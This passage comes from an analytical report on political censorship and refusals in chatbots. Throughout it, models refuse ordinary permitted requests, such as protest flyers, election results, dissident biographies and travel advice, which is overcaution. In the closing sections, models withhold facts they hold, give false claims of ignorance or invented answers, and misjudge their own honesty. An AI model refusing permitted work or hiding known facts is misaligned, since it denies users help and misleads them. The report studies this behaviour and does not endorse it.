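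This is good evidence that the language of the question is not the main cause. It is weaker evidence against gaps in the training data as a cause, because a model that did not pick up information about Pu Zhiqiang from its Chinese training text will still lack it when someone asks in English. Pan and Xu accept that training data may explain part of the difference.

#### The market and technical ability

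Chinese companies may also build for customers with different tastes, or may have had less money and computing power than their American rivals. To test this, Pan and Xu looked at the 30 less sensitive questions, which cover subjects such as Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the law against domestic violence and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these than of the more sensitive ones, and the gap with foreign models was much smaller, whereas a weak model should have struggled with both sets.

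That makes a general lack of ability an unlikely explanation. Market demand is harder to rule out, because it could apply to dissidents in particular. A Chinese bank, for example, might want a customer-service chatbot that never discusses Liu Xiaobo. But the bank would probably want this because of what the authorities might do, so the state would still be the ultimate cause.

The choice of the 30 questions creates a bigger problem. Pan and Xu confirmed that these subjects were less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them. A model trained on Chinese web pages therefore also had the most material to learn from on these subjects. A model that restricts information about dissidents and a model that never learned about them would both do better on these 30 questions, so the test can't be used to tell them apart.

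Some of the replies are hard to explain by missing data. One Chinese model described Liu as a Japanese scientist, even though the question called him a Nobel Peace Prize winner and a model that only lacked information could have repeated that. In a test separate from the 145 questions, Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suggest that a nearby rock inscription praising Mao may be the reason. An overly broad block is more plausible than missing data or a deliberate attempt to hide the site, because Mutianyu is a popular tourist destination.

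#### Before and after the rules

ChatGLM is the only Chinese model in the study that came out before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far less often than the other three. This would be expected if the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

The study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. It also provides little evidence about current chatbots, because seven of the nine models date from 2023. The results make a general lack of ability an unlikely cause. They also fit state pressure better than a general avoidance of controversy, since Chinese models answered most questions about China's leaders. This comparison is limited, however, because "Please tell me about Xi Jinping" is a neutral request that official material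 can satisfy, while a neutral answer about Gao Yu has to mention her arrest.

### The same request in China, abroad and in an invented town

Liu and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing each model's responses to nearly identical requests. They wrote requests from an ordinary citizen who wants help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. A request about tax reform, for example, was set in Suzhou and Chongqing, in Toronto and Vancouver, or in the invented towns of Pinehill and Lakeside. If a model helps the citizen in Toronto and refuses the one in Suzhou, neither the difficulty of the task nor general caution about politics can explain the difference.

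The requests varied in two other ways. Half asked for help organising other people, for instance in a petition, strike or peaceful protest, and half for help with something the citizen would do alone, such as writing an opinion piece. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. With 18 policy topics, this made 216 political requests. Another 12 requests concerned harmless community activities, such as a charity book drive.

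The researchers tested ten models, including four from large Chinese companies and four from American ones. The table shows how often the models refused in English. The last column is the refusal rate for organising others minus the rate for acting alone, across all three settings.

| Model | Refused: set in China | Refused: set in a foreign democracy | Effect of organising others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
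| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |
| All four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | +27 |
| All four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | +14.5 |

The Chinese models refused 28.5% of the requests set in invented towns, close to the rate for foreign democracies. This means that mentioning China, rather than just any place, raised the refusal rate. General caution can't explain such a large difference between requests about China and the others, though it may explain part of the difference for Doubao, which also refused most requests about democracies. A human check of 480 replies found a similar gap.

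#### Rallies in support of the government

Research on Chinese social media has found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together, whatever their politics. Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in chatbots. Among the Chinese models, opposing the government raised the refusal rate by 15 points, and organising others raised it by 27.

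Requests in support of the government are the most revealing. The Chinese models refused 23.6% of them when the citizen was acting alone and 53.7% when the citizen wanted to organise others. Among requests that opposed the government, the rate rose from 41.7% to 65.7%. A developer that only wanted to suppress opposition would have no reason to refuse to help someone plan a peaceful rally in favour of an official policy.

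This fits the logic of Chinese censorship well, but the average hides large differences between companies. DeepSeek even refused slightly fewer requests to organise than requests to act alone. Some of the effect also comes from a general reluctance to help organise people, since even charity events raised the refusal rate by 8 points. The remaining 19 points look political, but four Chinese models are too few to show statistically that Chinese models in general would behave this way.

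The Chinese models also refused 42% of the requests in which someone acting alone wanted to oppose the government. To find out whether the models mistook criticism for organising, the researchers asked them to classify the requests without fulfilling them. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek correctly classified 95% of the requests for solitary criticism as involving no mobilisation. Doubao refused even to classify most of the requests about organising in China, although classifying them would not help anyone organise.

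The models can therefore tell criticism from organising, but often refuse both. Liu and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Developers may restrict too much because the authorities punish a forbidden answer more severely than an unnecessary refusal. Ordinary safety training may have made the models more cautious about political subjects too. Or the models may have learned official attitudes from their training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons, and only the first involves a deliberate decision to satisfy the state.

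#### Fewer open refusals in Chinese

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising others had almost the same effect as in English, at about 29 points. The gap between China and foreign democracies was much smaller, at 18 points instead of 62, partly because the models refused less openly. They deflected or heavily qualified their replies to 23% of the political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. If these replies count as failures to help, the gap in Chinese grows to 32 points.

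That is still only about half the English gap, so deflection doesn't account for the whole difference. The 23% also includes replies that gave part of the help requested, so it isn't a pure measure of deflection. The Chinese results rest on preliminary coding by two AI reviewers, and the researchers are still collecting human labels for the full experiment.

#### American models and requests about China

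The American models also treated China differently, refusing 22.9% of the requests set there and none of those set in foreign democracies. Based on calculations from the published figures, they refused about two thirds of the requests to organise against the government in China, just under a quarter of those to organise in support of it, and almost none of the other requests set there.

Refusals by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's models more likely reflect concern for the user, who could go to prison for organising a protest in Suzhou but not in Toronto. The companies have no evident duty to protect the Chinese government from petitions. If so, the refusals were a response to Chinese repression but weren't meant to support it. The same concern might explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, but it is unlikely to explain those where the user wanted to act alone and in support of the government.

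Liu and colleagues also compared countries, much as Pan and Xu did, using requests for help with abuses such as rigging an election. They tested whether Chinese models were especially reluctant to help with these compared with equally harmful nonpolitical requests. The estimated difference was 18 points, but it could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Average refusal rates by country are therefore a poor guide to motive, because they depend heavily on which models a study includes.

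None of the requests in this experiment asked for facts about a person. A model that won't help with a petition in Beijing may still give a fair biography of someone jailed for starting one. The experiment is strong evidence that Chinese models treat Chinese politics differently, but only indirect evidence about how they treat dissidents.

### Newer models and facts critical of China

A July 2026 test, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), is closer to factual questions and includes more recent models. It mainly measures whether models will write social media posts that spread claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns. A model can score well by refusing propaganda or by refusing all political requests, so the test includes two comparisons. One uses 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The other uses 50 well-documented claims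 critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests.

The researchers asked for posts in four ways and counted a model as complying if its post stated the claim without weakening it. The table shows seven of the 19 models.

| Model | Complied: state campaign claims | Complied: uncontroversial claims | Complied: claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
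| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 70% | 83% |

When the claims were critical of China, compliance fell by 78 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and by less than ten points for ten of the 19 models. It rose for Claude Opus 5.

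General caution is an especially poor explanation for DeepSeek's results in the first column. V4 Flash wrote full-strength posts for two thirds of the claims from state campaigns, which Quelle and colleagues selected because they would do serious harm if people believed them. A developer worried about controversy in general would want its model to be more careful with those claims than with a documented fact about Tiananmen. Kimi K3, by contrast, was about equally unwilling to spread either kind of claim, so its figures fit a broad reluctance to post contentious claims.

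Moonshot's filter complicates that reading. It rejected 55 of the 200 requests about China before Kimi could answer them. These made up over a third of all the requests Kimi failed to comply with. No other model in the test had this kind of block.

GLM 5.2 is the clearest evidence that Chinese origin alone doesn't determine what a model will write. Its developer, Z.ai, is a Chinese company, yet the model's compliance fell by only seven points, less than that of any OpenAI model. One possible reason is that the Interim Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, while Quelle and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to various hosts. A developer could meet its obligations by filtering its domestic service and leave the weights less restricted, but the test can't confirm this explanation.

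The uncontroversial claims are bland facts about many countries, while the claims about China are mostly accusations. A model that tends to refuse requests involving accusations against any government would therefore comply less often with the China requests, which may be why the OpenAI models' compliance fell by 12 to 18 points. Testing equally serious and well-documented claims about the United States or Russia would distinguish this general caution from censorship specific to China. Without such a test, the best available comparison is with the non-Chinese models, and DeepSeek's drop was at least three times as large as any of theirs. All the requests were in English.

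### What paired prompts can show about motive

Asking a chatbot the same question about two countries shows whether the country affects the reply, but not who intended the difference. Anyone who infers a motive from the result can mistake general caution for state censorship, or the reverse.

The American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment treated China differently from every other country. A tester who saw only their replies might have wrongly concluded from this difference that OpenAI or Google was obeying Beijing.

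Equal treatment of different countries can also mislead a tester. For its study of spillover, CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories in April 2026, on subjects from food to political opposition. Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, whether the country was friendly or hostile to China. The replies contained phrases such as "a community with a shared future for mankind", Xi Jinping's signature slogan. A tester who only compared answers about Estonia with answers about Mongolia would have found equal treatment and might have attributed it to general caution.

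China's government has little reason to care what a chatbot says about ethnic minorities in Mongolia. The models most likely learned to give official lines on certain subjects and then extended this to countries nobody intended to cover. On the ten most affected topics, official messaging replaced much or all of the answer in 59% of cases in Mandarin, compared with 24% in English. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and had another AI model score the replies, so the exact rates are uncertain.

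The motive for a refusal is harder to define when training a model to avoid one topic also affects its answers on others. If DeepSeek trained its model to deflect questions about dissent in China, and the model then deflected a question about dissent in Estonia, the second refusal would be a by-product of censorship, even though no authority requested it.

To find out why a chatbot refuses to discuss Gao Yu, a tester could ask about similarly famous journalists whom other governments have jailed, and about similarly famous Chinese journalists who have never been in trouble. If the chatbot refuses only on Gao, neither a general reluctance to discuss jailed journalists nor a lack of data on Chinese journalists explains the refusal well. The questions also need matching wording. Pan and Xu introduced Ai Weiwei in their questions as a "pro-democracy activist", and acknowledge that calling him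 an artist might have produced different replies.

Even a perfect match would not show whether a regulator demanded the restriction, a manager guessed what the regulator wanted, or the model generalised from other examples. Establishing the cause requires evidence from the people involved, such as audit records, internal instructions or an admission like the one xAI made about Grok. The CAC's account of its 2025 campaign provides such evidence about companies, but the passages that Pan and Xu quote do not identify anyone whose name the improved filters block.

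## Silences in American and European chatbots

American companies, unlike Chinese ones, don't have to put their models through a government test of political answers, but their chatbots also refuse some political requests. The Oversight Board's study is the most detailed test of whether these chatbots will help users criticise rulers. Most of the evidence on whether they give basic facts about politicians concerns Google.

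### Flyers and limericks against ten governments

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent its requests to eight American models and two from DeepSeek, and published the results in July. It chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each jurisdiction, it asked about a named leader, a high office, a ruling institution and the government in general.

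Each model received seven requests about each target, and each request was repeated for a total of five attempts. Two of the seven were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were to justify or satirise violence. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 replies.

The Board wrote in English, from an internet address in Australia, and reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the optional filters off. The results therefore apply to the models, not to the apps that most people use. Software sorted the replies, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 97% of a test sample. It counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, so the refusal rates include some deflections.

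The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive group and 34% of those about the restrictive group. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a rate of 45% for China. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board found that the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain. DeepSeek's models don't account for the gap, since the American models alone refused about 16% of requests about the permissive group and 34% of those about the restrictive group, calculated from the published rates.

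These averages hide large differences. The Board gives both rates for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Refused: permissive jurisdictions | Refused: restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
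| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

("Claude Sonnet 4" is the Board's short name for version 4.5, and "DeepSeek-V3" is version 3.2.)

GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests regardless of where the government was, which looks like general caution. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama almost never refused requests about the permissive group, so general caution can't explain their refusals about the other group. Google's two models also differ completely from each other, which they presumably wouldn't if Google had a policy of protecting foreign rulers.

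The pattern is clearest for flyers against named leaders. The table shows how many of five requests each model refused.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III (UK) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
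| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Turkey and Taiwan don't fit a simple link between harsh laws and refusals. Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the authorities, but Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdoğan. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude refused four of the five flyers against President Lai. Claude's refusals about Taiwan extended beyond Lai. Across flyers and limericks, it refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive countries. Claude Opus 4, an older and larger Anthropic model, refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four.

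The Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT rows in the Board's table on Taiwan appear to be mislabelled. For example, the table lists refusals for Gemini 3 Flash, but according to the study's text that model refused nothing. The Claude rows match the text, so they are probably correct.

### A refused flyer is not a hidden fact

The Board never asked a model to describe a ruler's life or name the people he had jailed, so its refusal rates don't measure how often models withhold information. A model can refuse to write a flyer against a king and still supply the facts someone would need to write one.

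Llama refused all five requests for flyers against Xi, but when the Board asked whether to support China's Communist Party, it answered no and cited the suppression of dissent and human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* also provides evidence on whether models withhold facts. GPT-4o, an older model, refused none of Pan and Xu's 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Board's study shows that several American models give critics of some rulers less help than critics of others, but not that they conceal what those rulers did.

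Giving less help with flyers and satire still restricts ordinary political speech. A business that builds a writing tool on one of these models may unknowingly pass the restriction on.

#### What might cause the difference

The Board says it cannot determine the cause. It suggests that weak, inconsistent differences may come from associations in the training data and more consistent ones from post-training. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who led the research, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate checking by the companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects.

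The Associated Press emailed several of the companies about the study and received no immediate replies, according to Tang (2026) in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

The Board notes that all six companies tell users in their published terms not to break local laws. A developer that trained a model to respect this rule might accidentally teach it that insulting the King of Thailand is off limits everywhere. But xAI has the same rule, and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer, so the rule alone can't explain the refusals.

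#### When the user could go to prison

Concern for the user could justify some of these refusals, and may also explain why American models often refused to help organise protests in China in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The Board began its flyer request by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, and did not mention that the user was in Australia. A company could reasonably want its model to be more careful about a flyer for Bangkok than one for London.

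The answers to the opinion questions give this argument some support. The models refused 41% of these questions for both groups of countries, but when they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries. Of the 232 replies advising against protest there, 133 (57%) mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for the permissive countries. A difference this large suggests that the models at least associate the restrictive countries with danger to the user, although a model's stated reasons are unreliable.

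Concern for the user explains other results less well. It should have led chatbots to refuse requests about Erdoğan, whom Turkish law protects from insults, and it gives no reason to refuse flyers against Taiwan's president. Such refusals also deny help to people outside the country whose law is at issue. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane, who can legally protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. A flyer with a warning about the law would help them and still alert a user in Bangkok to the danger.

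No one appears to have repeated the Board's test on models released since March 2026. The nearest evidence comes from a different task. In the July test by Quelle and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was more willing to write posts stating documented facts critical of China than posts stating uncontroversial facts. That model is therefore unlikely to be generally reluctant to criticise Beijing, but it may still refuse to write a flyer for a protest in China.

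### How Google restricted political questions

Google's restrictions affected plain facts as well as criticism. In December 2023 the company said it would limit Gemini's responses to election-related questions. It later extended the limits to other products, including the AI summaries in its search results, saying that users depend on it for reliable, current information about elections.

In March 2024 TechCrunch found that Gemini answered questions about Indian parties, candidates and politicians with a preset message that it was "still learning how to answer this question". The change came days after India's government issued an advisory telling technology companies to get permission before launching new AI models. The timing suggests government pressure, but Google had announced its limits on election questions three months earlier, so the advisory may only have affected when or how Google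 applied them in India.

After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, Gemini would not answer questions about the attack. It replied, "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. A rule written to prevent errors about voting had blocked basic information about a crime, which Gemini could have given without expressing an opinion about Trump.

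*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) compared how Gemini and ChatGPT responded to prompts about elections. Gemini answered only 2% of them. ChatGPT restricted few, but some of its answers were wrong, including a claim that voting in EU elections is not compulsory in any member state. The researchers concluded that companies should restrict answers on critical subjects unless they have other effective safeguards. The best argument for Google's policy is that refusing questions about voting rules sends people elsewhere instead of risking misleading them with a wrong answer.

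The argument is much weaker for settled facts about people. In March 2025, Gemini still avoided many political questions, although OpenAI and Anthropic had already loosened their restrictions, according to TechCrunch's *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* (2025). Gemini also sometimes failed to identify the sitting president and vice president, which Google blamed on confusion over Trump's nonconsecutive terms. A reviewer for Android Authority, using the word "censored" loosely, called Gemini the most censored chatbot he had tested. He accepted most of its other limits but found its political blocks excessive.

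By autumn 2026 Google had largely changed its approach and reduced its refusals. In *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Laurie Richardson, a Google vice president, announced tools in Gemini and Google Search that would show polling places, registration deadlines and live results. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had all eased their restrictions on questions about the midterms. It also cites a study that found nearly a third of their voting answers incomplete or outdated. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026), published shortly before the vote, describes chatbots that got voting facts wrong and even recommended candidates. Google had earlier given such errors as the reason for its refusals.

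### Who won in 2020?

Some factual questions still went unanswered. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026, people noticed that AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search, would not say who had won the 2020 American presidential election. It named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024, but for 2020 it referred users to the Federal Election Commission's official results. This deflection left out Joe Biden's victory, a central fact of his career. The fact is also politically sensitive because Trump, who was president again by then, has never accepted his defeat.

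Google had the information. The Gemini app named Biden as the winner when Katz (2026) asked it, in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reports that AI Mode itself named him when journalists used connections in Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. A reporter in Britain also got a direct answer until she switched to an American connection. The silence therefore came from a restriction in the service that depended on where the user appeared to be, not from a gap in what the model had learned.

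Google said that AI Mode checks election answers against news reports or Associated Press data for recent contests and against historical records for older ones. It said there was a "technical gap" for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races. Molloy's best guess is that the check failed, so the system sent users elsewhere. By 6:35 p.m. Eastern on the day of the complaints, AI Mode was naming Biden again.

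There were reasons to suspect a political motive. Google had relabelled the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario on its American maps after Trump renamed them, and it had given a million dollars towards his inauguration. But the first screenshot, from the night before, supports Google's account. It showed AI Mode refusing to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election. She last ran in 2022, so the problem had affected answers about a 2022 Senate race before Google offered its explanation. The Gemini app also named Biden, which Google would have had little reason to allow if it were trying to please Trump.

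Google's account doesn't explain why users abroad got an answer. The company may have run the check only for American users, but it hasn't said so, and outsiders can't inspect the system. An accident is more likely than a favour to the president, though the published evidence doesn't settle the question.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that in September 2026 the American government's chatbot on America.gov gave some users answers about the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but refused to answer others. The refusals would be censorship in the strict sense if officials ordered them, because the government has an interest in the answers and also runs the service. But the mixed results could equally come from the ordinary randomness of a model's replies.

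### Putin in Russian, and the evidence on Mistral

The clearest case of an American chatbot withholding information about a ruler is Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared Bard with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat, using questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English about Vladimir Putin and his government, the Russian opposition, and American and Ukrainian politicians.

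Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine could find the information. Its refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that the Russian authorities had issued, according to leaked data related to Yandex. This does not show that Google followed the guidelines or even knew of them, since a company worried about repeating war propaganda might restrict many of the same subjects.

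Besides giving Russian-speaking users no answer about Putin, Bard was more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about the Russian government's opponents, such as Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Nothing suggests that anyone at Google intended this pattern.

The two newer ChatGPT models in the study, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, made fewer factual errors, but still made more in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. When Urman and Makhortykh later checked Gemini, they found that its political restrictions went beyond those Google had confirmed. This is more serious than the refusals themselves, because even a user who had read Google's announcement would not have known everything Gemini withheld.

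No one appears to have repeated the comparison of politicians on 2026 chatbots. The closest update is a test that the research group Policy Genome published in January. Its founder put seven questions about Russian war propaganda to six models: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Yandex's Alice (Samokhodskyi, 2026, *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*). One question was whether the Bucha massacre, in which Russian forces killed Ukrainian civilians, had been staged. Euronews (2026) reports that Alice refused to answer the questions in English. The questions concern events in the war, so the test can't show whether Gemini now gives a normal biography of Putin in Russian.

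There is little evidence about European chatbots. Neither the Board nor Urman and Makhortykh tested Mistral. In the study by Noels and colleagues, Mistral Large seldom refused requests about people born in China or Russia, and Mistral Small did well in Aleph Alpha's benchmark. Those results make it unlikely that Mistral's models protected Chinese or Russian leaders in particular. They are hardly any evidence about French politicians, who would be the obvious people for a French company to treat cautiously.

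### Are these restrictions equivalent to Chinese ones?

Fortune (2026) reported that American models may not be entirely immune from Beijing's censorship, citing the Board's study and work by Waight and colleagues on state media. The evidence supports this modest claim, but saying that American and Chinese restrictions are equivalent would go much further.

Gemini 3 Pro and Llama refused about as many of the Board's flyer requests concerning the restrictive group as DeepSeek's two models did, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused far more. These results seem at first to support even the larger claim. Judged by this measure alone, Anthropic restricted political speech more than DeepSeek.

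The opinion questions about China give the opposite result. DeepSeek-V3 answered all 60 and took the government's side every time, and R1 did so in 84% of 56 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 clear answers, 3% of which favoured the government, and Grok 4 Fast favoured it in 2% of 60. Models with similar refusal rates can therefore differ widely in how often they favour the same rulers. The comparison may also make DeepSeek look better than it would in its own app, because the Board used copies hosted by Google, without the app's filters.

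Users of both American and Chinese chatbots often can't see the limits on the answers or learn who set them. American users of AI Mode couldn't tell a failed check from a political decision. ChatGPT's blocked names and Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump raised the same problem.

China requires companies to restrict political content and audits their models, whereas these cases contain no evidence that a law made Google or Anthropic refuse. American companies may still face informal pressure, and the US government is taking more interest in their models' answers about politics. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert calls the agency's premise speculative and argues that the refusals the Board documented deserve more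 attention.

Google's limits were also narrower. They mostly concerned elections and politicians, while Chinese models restrict history, religion and the names of dissidents as well. AI Mode sent users to official results that name Biden as the winner, but R1 gave stock statements of the Chinese government's position instead of an answer.

It is harder to generalise about who benefits. The Chinese restrictions mainly protect one ruling party, while Google's election limits applied to Trump and his opponents alike. But a neutral rule can still favour one side, and some American refusals were not even-handed. Claude wrote flyers against Trump but not against Xi. Bard would not answer questions in Russian about Vladimir Putin, a refusal that the Russian government could benefit from without having requested it.

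## Knowledge withheld and knowledge missing

Suppose a chatbot replies that it has no information about Gao Yu. If the model's training data never mentioned her, the reply is true, and knowledge of her arrest is missing. If testers can get the same model to report her arrest, the reply is false, and that knowledge is being withheld. A true admission of ignorance prompts the reader to look elsewhere, but a false one misleads the reader, as does an invented story.

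A web search can supply a fact the model never learned, but it may not help with a subject the model has learned to avoid, because the model still writes the answer and can leave out what the search found.

"Knowledge" here means that a model can state a fact, or reliably tell it from false alternatives, without a search and without a question that gives the fact away. It doesn't imply that the model understands the fact or intends to hide it.

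### Evidence that a model holds a fact

The simplest evidence that knowledge is withheld rather than missing is an occasional correct answer. Replies to the same question vary, so a model may give a wrong answer nine times and the correct one the tenth. One correct reply is strong evidence if it includes details that are hard to guess, such as the name Charter 08, but very weak evidence if the question only allows yes or no.

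A model's written reasoning may contain facts that its answer leaves out. QwQ-32B, for example, described the Tiananmen crackdown in its reasoning and then declined to discuss it. Testers can also show a model its own reply and ask whether it is accurate. If the model labels its false replies as false, it probably has information that contradicts them. Researchers who download a model can also examine the numbers it computes as it runs, which may differ between true and false statements.

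Showing that a model does not hold a fact is much harder. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that for 7.2% of questions, on average, a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts but still ranked it above every wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to a limitation in how models generate text. If a model never mentioned Gao Yu's arrest in a thousand answers about her, a tester would therefore have good evidence that the model doesn't readily give the fact, but not that it lacks it.

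### Recovering facts from two Qwen models

Casademunt and colleagues provide the best evidence that some models withhold political facts. They began with 12 subjects that are sensitive in China, including three people (Liu Xiaobo, the Dalai Lama and Xi Jinping). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each subject, focusing on its best-known aspects. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered every question five times, and another model scored each answer from 0 (false) to 100 (accurate), giving refusals 50. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for testing.

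They then compiled a list of facts for each question. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims. A claim became a reference fact if it appeared at least three times and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For the question about what led to Liu's detention in late 2008, the facts include his part in drafting Charter 08 and the charge of "inciting subversion of state power".

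The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, collecting ten replies to each question. A fact counted as recovered if the ten replies stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

The researchers tried several ways to raise these figures, including changing the prompts, altering the models' internal activity, and training the models further. The training was the most revealing. It used up to 5,000 examples in which a user asks whether an earlier answer was honest and the reply tells the truth. None of the examples concerned the censored subjects.

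| Share of reference facts over ten replies | Recovered | Contradicted | Never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after honesty training | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, after honesty training | 77.3% | 16.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for reference | 97.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The smaller model could not have learned about Charter 08 from the examples, because they never mentioned it. It also could not have picked up an American model's knowledge from their wording, because Qwen3-32B had generated them. The additional facts must already have been in the smaller model's weights.

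The share of contradicted facts fell by more than half after the training, whereas it should have risen if the training had only made the model more willing to guess. The model may not have remembered all of the 73.2%, since some of the reference facts are easy to infer from the questions. But inference probably doesn't account for most of the increase, because the original model had the same questions to infer from.

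Qwen3-32B gained much less because it already gave most of the facts some of the time. It mentioned 44.9% of them in an average reply and 68.8% across ten replies. Its restriction therefore works unevenly, and a user who asks once may get a false answer while another gets a true one.

The improvement may have little to do with honesty. Training on a standard set of ordinary chat examples also made the models more truthful, but training on the same questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model did not. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that further training may undo some of the earlier censorship training. Either explanation supports the conclusion that the facts were already in the models.

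The result also holds for much larger models. The researchers used two prompting techniques, without retraining, on three of them. The better technique for each model raised the share of recovered facts from 26.1% to 92.0% for a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, from 41.3% to 91.7% for MiniMax-M2.5, and from 39.5% to 80.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B.

#### When the models graded their own replies

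Casademunt and colleagues also had the two Qwen models judge whether their original replies were truthful. They used only clearly true or clearly false replies and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on each kind. Guessing would score 50%. When the replies were presented as another model's work, Qwen3-32B reached 86.3% and the smaller model 83.2%. GPT-4.1-mini, the uncensored reference model, reached 91.8% and 96.3% on the same replies.

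Asking a model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased gave worse results. Qwen3-32B fell to 75.3% and the smaller model to 34.4%, well below chance. The smaller model flagged a problem in 51.6% of its truthful replies but only 20.5% of its untruthful ones. Users who ask a chatbot whether it has just misled them may therefore get an answer less reliable than a guess.

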